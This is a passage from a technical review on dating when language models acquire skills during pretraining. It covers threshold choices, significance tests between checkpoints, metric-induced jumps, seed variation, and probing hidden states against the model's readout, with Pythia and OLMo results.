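A threshold can also be relative, such as half of the best score a model reaches. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares the two kinds of threshold on nine models. The researchers dated each task in each model, ranked the tasks by date, and correlated the rankings for every pair of models.

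| Threshold | Mean correlation between models |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 |

They suggest that relative thresholds do worse because these thresholds depend on each model's peak score. A weak model that peaks at 10% on a task reaches half its best score at 5%, when it still can't do the task.

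Another part of the gap may come from how the two kinds of threshold treat tasks that a model never learns. A fixed threshold gives all of these tasks the same date, just after the end of training. Two models that fail the same hard tasks then agree on a large block of the ranking, even if they learned the other tasks in different orders. A relative threshold gives almost every task its own date. Fixed thresholds are still the better choice, but it's worth recomputing the correlation on only the tasks that both models learned.

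### Sampling error between checkpoints

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 pairs at 50%, that is 1.6 percentage points. If two such accuracies are treated as coming from separate samples, their difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so two checkpoints must differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

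Checkpoints normally face the same pairs, which allows a sharper test. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 53% because 90 pairs change from fail to pass and 60 change from pass to fail. McNemar's test looks only at the pairs that changed:

(90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.4

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The separate-samples test gives only 1.3 for the same two accuracies. McNemar's test helps more when fewer pairs change, so it is most useful for neighbouring checkpoints. If the results at the two checkpoints were unrelated, about 500 pairs would change, and McNemar's test would also give 1.3.

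Both tests assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from a template often share key words. If 1,000 pairs use 50 verbs, with 20 pairs per verb, and results for pairs with the same verb correlate at 0.2, the set is about as informative as 208 independent pairs (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)). The standard error grows from 1.6 to 3.5 points, and the difference needed between separate samples grows from 4.4 to 9.6 points.

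A bootstrap takes care of both problems:

1. Draw 50 verbs at random from the 50 in the set, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the change in accuracy between the two checkpoints on all the pairs with those verbs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the interval for the change.

The interval still applies only to that template.

### False alarms across paradigms and checkpoints

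Testing all 67 BLiMP paradigms for a change at the 5% level produces about three false alarms on average when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%. Comparing consecutive checkpoints in a series of ten requires 603 tests, which would produce about 30 false alarms on average.

The strictest common remedy divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 67 tests on separate samples of 1,000 pairs, this raises the required difference from 4.4 to 7.5 points. A milder remedy limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. Rivière and Trott used this milder correction when testing many attention heads for a link with word-sense performance.

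A first crossing can also happen by luck, and each early checkpoint adds another chance. Suppose the threshold is two standard errors above the floor. A model whose true score stays at the floor has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold at any one checkpoint, but more than a one-in-three chance of crossing it at least once in 20 checkpoints if the errors are independent. Using the same pairs at every checkpoint makes the errors more alike, which lowers this chance but makes a false crossing more likely to last for several checkpoints. Checking the date on a fresh set of pairs guards against such false crossings.

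### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a test counts it only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The exact-match score stays near zero for most of this progress and then rises sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They found that many of the jumps became smooth under a metric that gives partial credit. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

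A pass rate on minimal pairs can create a jump too. Suppose the average margin rises by exactly 1 nat per checkpoint, from −3 to 3, and that margins follow a normal distribution. The pass rate then depends on how much the pairs differ from one another:

| Average margin (nats) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, standard deviation of 1 nat | 0% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
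| Pass rate, standard deviation of 4 nats | 23% | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

The model improves at the same speed in both rows. Pairs from a single template tend to be alike, so their pass rate may rise more abruptly than the pass rate for varied sentences.

Later work showed that the metric doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. The metric alone doesn't explain the induction jump either, because the prefix-matching score rises abruptly even though it is a continuous average of attention weights.

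A continuous metric isn't always better for dating an onset. Mean rank, for example, can improve a great deal before any induction takes place. A margin helps find when a preference starts to form, while a pass rate helps find when that preference starts to determine the outcome. If the pass rate jumps while the median margin rises steadily, the jump isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

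### Variation between training runs

Adding test items reduces sampling error, but it doesn't show how much an onset would vary between training runs. To measure that, researchers train the same model with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and usually the order of the training text.

The evidence so far suggests that early onsets are fairly stable across seeds. The induction onsets that Aoyama and colleagues measured varied little over three seeds. *PolyPythias* found similar learning phases across seeds and sizes, apart from some outlier runs. Rivière and Trott reproduced their analysis of the smallest Pythia model across all its seeds. But two skills that appear close together may still appear in a different order in another run.

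The best way to test whether one skill emerges before another is to compare their onsets within each run and count how often the same skill comes first. If the order were random, three runs would all agree 25% of the time, five runs 6% and ten runs 0.2%. Agreement across three seeds is therefore weak evidence, but the ten runs of a PolyPythias model can give much stronger evidence. Runs in which both onsets fall between the same two checkpoints count as ties.

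### Several measures on one small model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains the most complete example of dating several skills in one training run. The model has two attention-only layers, about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

They divided the run into stages without first choosing any skills. At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient, which reflects how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. To estimate it, they moved the weights at random around their current values and measured how much the loss rose on average. They placed the stage boundaries where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

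They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads that matched these stages:

| What they measured | How they measured it | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | how far predictions are from the frequencies with which each token follows the current one | closest match around step 900 |
| Longer sequences | loss at position *n* of ordinary text, divided by loss on the last token of 1,000 common *n*-token sequences | large gain for *n* = 3 and 4, steps 900 to 6,500 |
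| Previous-token heads | attention to the previous token | rise in two first-layer heads, steps 6,500 to 17,000 |
| Induction heads | prefix-matching score | rise in two second-layer heads, steps 8,500 to 17,000 |
| Use of context | in-context learning score, with the opposite sign | improvement alongside the induction heads |

The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer sequences, and then built the induction circuit from the first layer upwards. The heads that would later form this circuit began to write to and read from the same parts of the hidden state between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any induction.

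The word-pair score needs its own dating rule because it is best when the model predicts from the current token alone and should get worse once the model uses more context. Its date is the checkpoint with the closest match, where the score was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

The score for longer sequences is harder to trust by itself. Dividing by the loss on common sequences is meant to remove the effect of general improvement, but it doesn't remove all of it. If the two losses fall from 6 and 3 nats to 5 and 2, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5 even though both losses fell by the same amount. Separate evidence supports the score in this case. During the same stage, removing the model's information about token positions began to increase its loss, and a model needs that information to learn sequences of three or more tokens.

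Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries depend on their choices of checkpoint spacing, how much to smooth the curve, whether to take slopes against the step or its logarithm, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. They also searched for measures that changed in each stage, so the match between stages and measures is partly a result of that search. They found no significant change during the fifth stage. Still, the first four stages appeared in all five seeds they trained, and the fifth split into further stages in three of them.

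### The order of simple tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* covers more skills in larger models. Its suite has 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain operations, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. Each prompt includes worked examples, and the model's answer must match the expected answer exactly.

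Copying came first in every family of models, along with simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Changing case came next, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally many harder and composite tasks. With a threshold of 80%, the correlation between any two models' rankings ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, which is strong agreement given that the models differed in size and training text.

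Cheng and colleagues used the same suite, which they count as 130 tasks, to ask whether earlier training on symbolic data changes the order. They kept only the 17 tasks on which at least one of their four versions reached 80% within the 100 billion tokens. The rule is sensible, since a task that no version learns has no onset to compare, but it limits the result to tasks easy enough for a small model. Some versions didn't learn all 17 tasks, so each comparison between two versions covers only 10 to 15.

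The correlations between versions ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, but they are too uncertain to show that one kind of symbolic data changes the order more than another. With 15 tasks, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.05 and 0.85. Cheng and colleagues also trained only one full run per version. They trained extra seeds for 10 billion tokens, but used them to compare internal representations instead of onsets.

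Some of the individual dates are also unreliable, because at least five of the 17 tasks have only 20 to 26 test items. On a 20-item task, a model with a true accuracy of 65% will reach the 80% threshold (16 correct answers) about 12% of the time. Any of these small tasks could easily move a few places in the ranking.

### When an order shows dependence

Even if one skill reliably appears before another, the model may not need the earlier skill to learn the later one. The composite tasks seem ideal for testing whether it does, because their parts are known. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before only one part, and in three it appeared before both.

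The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem, because exact-match scoring makes a composite harder than its parts. If a model translates a word correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will do both correctly only 76.5% of the time. It then passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the composite, even if it needs no extra learning to combine them.

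The exceptions may also come from the test items. All three composites that emerged before both of their parts involve giving a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence as input, while the composites use a single word, so the composites may be easier.

Models can also learn skills in a consistent order because some are harder than others, even if no skill depends on another. Most models will learn to capitalise a letter before they learn the currency of a small country, but there is no reason to think the second requires the first. How often the relevant words appear in the training text could explain such an order, and it can also affect the order of onsets in linear probes.

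The order in which a circuit's parts form can depend on the training task, even when the circuit is well understood. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, previous-token attention began to rise before induction heads appeared, but in the simplified retrieval task that Muşat and colleagues analysed, it formed last. The order differed even though the induction circuit needs both parts in either case, probably because attending to the previous token already helps to predict common sequences in ordinary text, whereas in the retrieval task it is useless until the other parts exist.

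Two measures can also rise together during training without being related. Rivière and Trott found that in the smallest Pythia model, the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85% of the variation over time in how well the model separated word senses. Any head whose attention rose steadily would therefore seem to track the skill. Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads they had identified, and this did lower performance, most clearly in that model.

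Disabling a head in a checkpoint shows whether that checkpoint uses the head. To show that learning one skill depends on another, researchers have to change the earlier skill during training and see whether this affects the later one. Singh and colleagues did this for the induction circuit, and Chen and colleagues did it for grammatical attention in BERT.

The same method can also provide evidence against a dependence that the timing suggests, as it did for few-shot accuracy and copying in the experiment by Şahin and colleagues.

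## Separating what a model encodes from what its outputs show

A model's hidden states can contain the information a task needs before its outputs reflect it. Outputs also depend on the readout, which changes during pretraining. A skill's onset measured from outputs may therefore mark when the readout and hidden states became compatible, rather than when the model first encoded the information. He and colleagues call information *available* when a linear probe can recover it from the hidden state, and *expressed* when the model's own readout gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one.

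### Three ways for a logit to change

If *h* is the hidden state and *w* is a token's readout row, the token's logit is *h* · *w*. Between two checkpoints it changes by

change in logit = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The three terms are the effect of changing only the hidden state, the effect of changing only the row, and an effect that exists only if both have changed. The equation also works for the margin between two answers if *w* is the difference between their rows.

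Suppose a model encodes subject number along a single direction. Between two checkpoints, the strength of this signal grows from 1 to 3, and the difference between the output matrix's rows for *are* and *is* along that direction grows from 0.1 to 1. The logit margin between the two words is the product of these values, so it rises from 0.1 to 3. The change in the hidden state alone contributes 0.2 of this 2.9 increase, the change in the readout alone contributes 0.9, and the joint term contributes 1.8, but only the total is visible in the logits.

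In the earlier example, *The keys to the cabinet*, Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000 favours *is* with the readout from that step and *are* with the final readout. Since *h* is the same in both cases, Δ*h* is zero and only the middle term remains, so the difference comes entirely from the readout.

A linear probe can do better than either readout because it can use any direction in the hidden state, whereas a readout chooses between *are* and *is* using only the difference between its rows for those two words. If the model encodes grammatical number along some other direction, a probe can recover it, but the readout's choice will not reflect it.

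### When the readout takes shape

He and colleagues tracked the readouts of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and of OLMo-2-7B over 32 checkpoints each. They fitted a shared set of directions, called features, so that each row of the readouts at every checkpoint was a sum of a few features. They combined six measures of how much the features changed between neighbouring checkpoints, and looked for a window where several measures were high together.

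In all three Pythia models, the window ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers shifted the six measures independently in time and recomputed the score 200 times. The window's score was clearly higher than the shifted scores in the two smaller models (*p* = .005) and less clearly so in the largest (*p* = .04). In OLMo-2-7B, the highest score fell between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it wasn't clearly higher than the shifted scores (*p* = .12).

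The readout rows also began to reflect meaning at about this time. He et al. trained classifiers to predict from a token's row whether it belonged to a category such as animals. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy across 35 categories rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training, and every category was decodable by step 1,000.

Pythia's induction heads form at around the same steps where its readout changes fastest. Anyone who uses Pythia's outputs to estimate when induction emerges is therefore measuring it during that change.

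### Subject number at step 512

The clearest gap between what a model encodes and what its outputs show is in subject–verb agreement. The simplest test has 320 prompts, which combine the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases such as *to the cabinet*. The probe predicts from the final hidden state whether the subject is plural. To keep the probe from succeeding by memorising nouns, He and colleagues always tested it on nouns that were not in its training data.

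These are the results for the tasks on which the probe started near chance:

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's choice, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model's choice, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement with varied phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
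| 1B, agreement with varied phrases | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| 6.9B, *herself* or *himself* (BLiMP) | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

At step 512, subject number was almost fully decodable in both models, but the models' choices between verb forms were at or below chance. On the first four tasks, those choices had improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, so the length of the delay is uncertain and may be far less than 488 updates.

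The last row shows no such lead. On BLiMP's reflexive pronouns, the probe and the model's choices improved together, and by step 2,000 the probe scored 85%, below the model's 90%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe covers only the pairs whose correct answer is *herself* or *himself*, while the model's score covers all the reflexive pairs. The result is still a reason not to assume that models encode every BLiMP paradigm before their outputs show it.

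Some gaps between probe accuracy and output accuracy remained at the end of training. Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb after a subject relative clause, as in *The author that admires the senators*, only 75% of the time, although the probe's accuracy was 100%. A successful probe therefore doesn't mean that the model will soon produce the right outputs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly finds, for syntax more broadly, that how well a probe recovers the grammatical structure of BLiMP's sentences doesn't explain how many minimal pairs a model passes.

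### What readout swaps can show

A readout swap multiplies the hidden states of one checkpoint by the readout of another. If a later checkpoint's readout gets more answers right from the same hidden states, the earlier checkpoint's own readout was limiting its score.

At step 512, He and colleagues tried swapping in the readouts of all the other intermediate checkpoints, but even the best one stayed at chance on the simple agreement prompts. This complicates their argument that an output-based date can reflect when the readout caught up with the hidden states. If no later intermediate readout can extract subject number from the step-512 hidden states, then the hidden states probably had to change too, by moving the information to a direction that the readout could use.

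At step 1,000, the final readout raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the simple prompts from .800 to .925. The researchers then rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes alignment, and accuracy fell to .566. Rotation preserves the angles and distances between token rows, so the gain must depend on how the readout is oriented relative to the hidden states, not on how it arranges tokens relative to one another.

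This makes the *keys to the cabinet* example weaker evidence than it first appears, because that example uses the final readout without alignment. The gain could still be real, since turning rows towards the hidden states is part of what a readout has to learn. The rotation also fits about 50,000 rows at once, and could easily misplace the one direction that separates *are* from *is*.

He and colleagues also found that the agreement signal is concentrated in a small part of the readout. They rebuilt the final readout from its features and applied it to step-1,000 hidden states, which gave an accuracy of .900. Removing eight selected features lowered this to .487, while removing eight similar ones raised it to .931. Keeping only the selected eight gave .938. Using the same method, they found no small set of features for indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two people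 receives an object.

The researchers also measured next-token loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages, with English making up only 2.3% of the scored tokens. Applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats but raised the English loss by 0.73 nats. Even the best swap for English lowered the loss by just 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. A lagging readout may therefore matter much less for tests on ordinary English text than the nine-language average suggests.

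Swapping readouts between checkpoints can also expose a faulty checkpoint. When Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000 were combined with later readouts, the loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with that from step 116,000, and 2.95 with that from step 130,000. Any curve for that model is best drawn without step 116,000.

### Training the readout faster or slower

To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, from the same starting weights. Three models used different learning rates for the readout: a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, and four times the normal rate. The fourth kept the normal rate but halved the warmup, the early period in which the learning rate rises to its peak.

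| Readout learning rate | Step at which a typical feature peaked | Loss at 0.27 billion tokens, relative to normal | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | +0.88 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 0 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | −1.20 | 3.37 |

The early gap between availability and expression was smaller when the readout learned faster. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the two higher learning rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. In the slow run, replacing the step-256 readout with the step-512 readout lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and this improvement remained after alignment. In the fast run, each checkpoint performed best with its own readout. Halving the warmup did not move the typical peak from step 64.

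These runs are the best evidence that the speed of the readout affects output-based dates, because the researchers changed that speed directly. They didn't test grammar or induction; availability meant predicting which of four classes, from common to rare, the next token belonged to. Each setting had only one run. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, because the readout held about 42% of the parameters in these runs, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the readout's learning rate also changed the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't separate the readout's contribution from theirs as cleanly as a swap does.

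Early losses can mislead comparisons of training recipes. At 0.27 billion tokens, the fast and slow runs were 2.08 nats apart, but they finished within 0.04 nats of each other. A skill may appear earlier under one recipe only because the readout develops faster.

### Running a probe with its controls

A test that separates availability from expression needs little beyond the saved checkpoints:

1. Choose items with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a shared label, such as a singular or plural subject.
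2. Save the final hidden state at the position just before the answer, after the model's last normalisation step.
3. Train a linear probe on some of the items and test it on others, keeping items that share a noun or a name pair together.
4. Train the same probe on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone, and on shuffled labels.
5. Score the checkpoint's own readout on the same items.
6. Score the readouts of neighbouring and later checkpoints on the same hidden states, with and without alignment.

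The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

| Probe | Own readout | Other readouts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than its controls | at chance | at chance | no sign that the model encodes the label |
| Well above its controls | at chance | above chance | the readout is behind |
| Well above its controls | at chance | at chance | the label lies in a direction that no tested readout uses |
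| Below the own readout | above chance | any | the probe is too weak to set an upper limit |

Indirect object identification shows why step 4 matters. One prompt reads *Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to*, and the probe has to classify the recipient as the first or the second name. The probe scored .928 on Pythia-6.9B at initialisation, probably because random weights still mix enough information about word order into the hidden state for a classifier to use. A score of .95 on a later checkpoint would therefore show almost no learning.

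Using the untrained model as a control catches this, but a control on the prompt's tokens wouldn't, because He and colleagues wrote the prompts in pairs with the same words in a different order. Probes on number comparison have a similar problem. They start at 86% to 89%, probably because they can learn a value for each number.

Researchers disagree about which control to use. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes giving each word a random label that only the probe could learn, and comparing accuracy on these labels with accuracy on the real ones. In one of its comparisons, probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately from a random representation as from a trained model, but the gap in accuracy between real and random labels was much larger for the trained model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need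 controls but objects to this one. A word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe can do well on that task by memorising words. For checkpoints, the untrained model is a more natural baseline because it has the same architecture and receives the same inputs.

Probing BLiMP sentences needs further controls. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) probed 25 finished models on these sentences. They subtracted the average hidden state for each token so that the probe couldn't rely on the word's identity. They also ran a probe on the token just before the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there should be no sign of the error yet.

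A probe can miss information that a model's outputs show. One study trained probes on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then compared the probe's scores for the two sentences in each BLiMP pair. In small models, this did up to 13.4 points worse than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, while in some larger models it did up to 6.9 points better. If a probe fails on a small model or an early checkpoint, the model may still encode the information.

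In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from scrambled ones. On BLiMP, probe scores correlated with log probability at only 0.23 to 0.31, so the two methods measure partly different things. They tested only final checkpoints, so their results don't show which method would detect grammar earlier in training.

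### When the onset follows the vocabulary

Even a probe whose accuracy starts at chance may be detecting words instead of the intended skill. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on four sets of sentence pairs at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The onset was the first checkpoint where accuracy averaged over all 16 layers reached 70%. The word-only score comes from a classifier that is given the words in a sentence, but not their order or any hidden state.

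| Probe | Example of a contrast | Word-only score | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | *betrayed* or *greeted* the woman | 86% | step 1,000 |
| Sentiment | *excellent* or *terrible* food | 80% | step 2,000 |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to *protect* or to *humiliate* her brother | 63% | step 5,000 |
| Syntax | *the finished report* or *finished the report* | 59% | step 6,000 |

Datasets that were easier to separate by words alone had earlier onsets. Four datasets would fall into this exact order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. The 70% threshold is a bigger problem, because it is below the word-only score for the first two datasets. At their onsets, the probes scored 76% and 79%, still worse than a classifier with no access to the model. These onsets are therefore weak evidence of when the model learned anything about morality or sentiment.

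A better test uses different words in training and testing. For moral meaning in context, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. In the finished model, the probe scored 84.8% and the word-only classifier 59.8%. Over training, the probe's score on unseen kinds of sentence rose from 55% to 67% by step 2,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. This curve is a much better basis for dating an onset than ordinary probe accuracy. The syntax pairs had no equivalent test, so their late onset may reflect either slower learning or a lack of words that help the probe.

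*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests for the same problem using 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label for what they require. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-only classifier by 12 to 23 points, depending on the label. Opposing BLiMP paradigms could serve the same purpose for syntax, since a word that points to the right answer in one set would point to the wrong answer in the other.

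### Measuring fragility

Probe accuracy has another weakness after an onset, because it can reach its ceiling while the hidden states are still changing. On the moral-word pairs, it was about 95% from step 4,000 to step 36,000. To get more information from this period, Reblitz-Richardson measured *fragility* in three steps:

1. Train a probe on a layer's normal hidden states.
2. Add random noise to the test hidden states, at levels such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
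3. Record the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 60%, called the critical noise.

A low critical noise means the probe depends on a distinction that small disturbances can erase. The average critical noise over layers fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which looked like a slow weakening that accuracy had not shown.

Most of this trend was an effect of scale. The typical size of a hidden-state value was about 0.13 in early layers and 1.0 in late ones, so noise of size 1 was nearly eight times the signal in early layers but equal to it in late ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer at each checkpoint, the average critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

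Reblitz-Richardson recommends the rescaled measure for comparing layers and the raw measure for comparisons within a layer, including across checkpoints. For tracking checkpoints, however, the rescaled measure seems safer than the raw one, because rescaling also removed most of the change over training.

Fragility also doesn't help identify when a skill first appears. If probe accuracy without noise is below 60%, the critical noise is by definition the lowest value on the scale, so it can't rise until the probe already works. Fragility may be more useful for comparing skills that models have already learned. After fine-tuning on three different texts, models had almost the same probe accuracy, but the one trained on repeated moral statements was more fragile. With rescaling, that difference was only just statistically significant.

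### Which of the three datasets depend on the readout

None of these studies dated induction or the in-context learning score with swapped readouts. The following table is therefore an inference from how each score works:

| Score | Does the readout affect it directly? | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | no, it uses attention weights | none for the readout |
| Copying score | yes, it multiplies a head's output by the readout | recompute it with a later readout |
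| Repeated-sequence accuracy | yes | recompute it with a later readout, and split it by token frequency |
| In-context learning score | yes, at both positions | recompute both losses with a later readout |
| Minimal pairs | yes, at every scored token | swap readouts, and add a probe where the pairs share a label |

Prefix matching can therefore serve as a reference point for the other induction scores. If it rises several checkpoints before repeated-sequence accuracy, one possible cause is a lagging readout. Another is that accuracy doesn't reflect any improvement until the correct token ranks first. Applying a later checkpoint's readout to the same hidden states can help distinguish these causes. If accuracy rises, the readout was part of the delay.

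Random tokens may make the lag worse. During training, a token's row moves towards the hidden state only when that token is the correct answer, which seldom happens for rare tokens. Their rows probably take longer to become useful, so a model might complete repeats of common tokens well before repeats of rare ones. That gap wouldn't prove that the readout is responsible, because the model also has fewer chances to learn rare tokens as inputs.

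The in-context learning score should be less sensitive to readout error, because any error that adds equally to the loss at both positions cancels out. The 0.06 nat gain from the English swap at step 512 is also unlikely to explain much of the score's jump of about 0.25 nats, although the swap sample had fewer than 4,000 English tokens.

The risk for minimal pairs depends on the paradigm. Subject–verb agreement has a clear label to probe and showed a gap in both Pythia models, so an early agreement onset warrants the full procedure. Many other paradigms, such as islands, have no label that a probe could read before the critical word, so readout swaps are the main check for them. A lagging readout might also explain part of the delay between the formation of syntactic attention structure and the rise in BLiMP accuracy. Testing this would require saving the final hidden states as well as the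 scores at each checkpoint.
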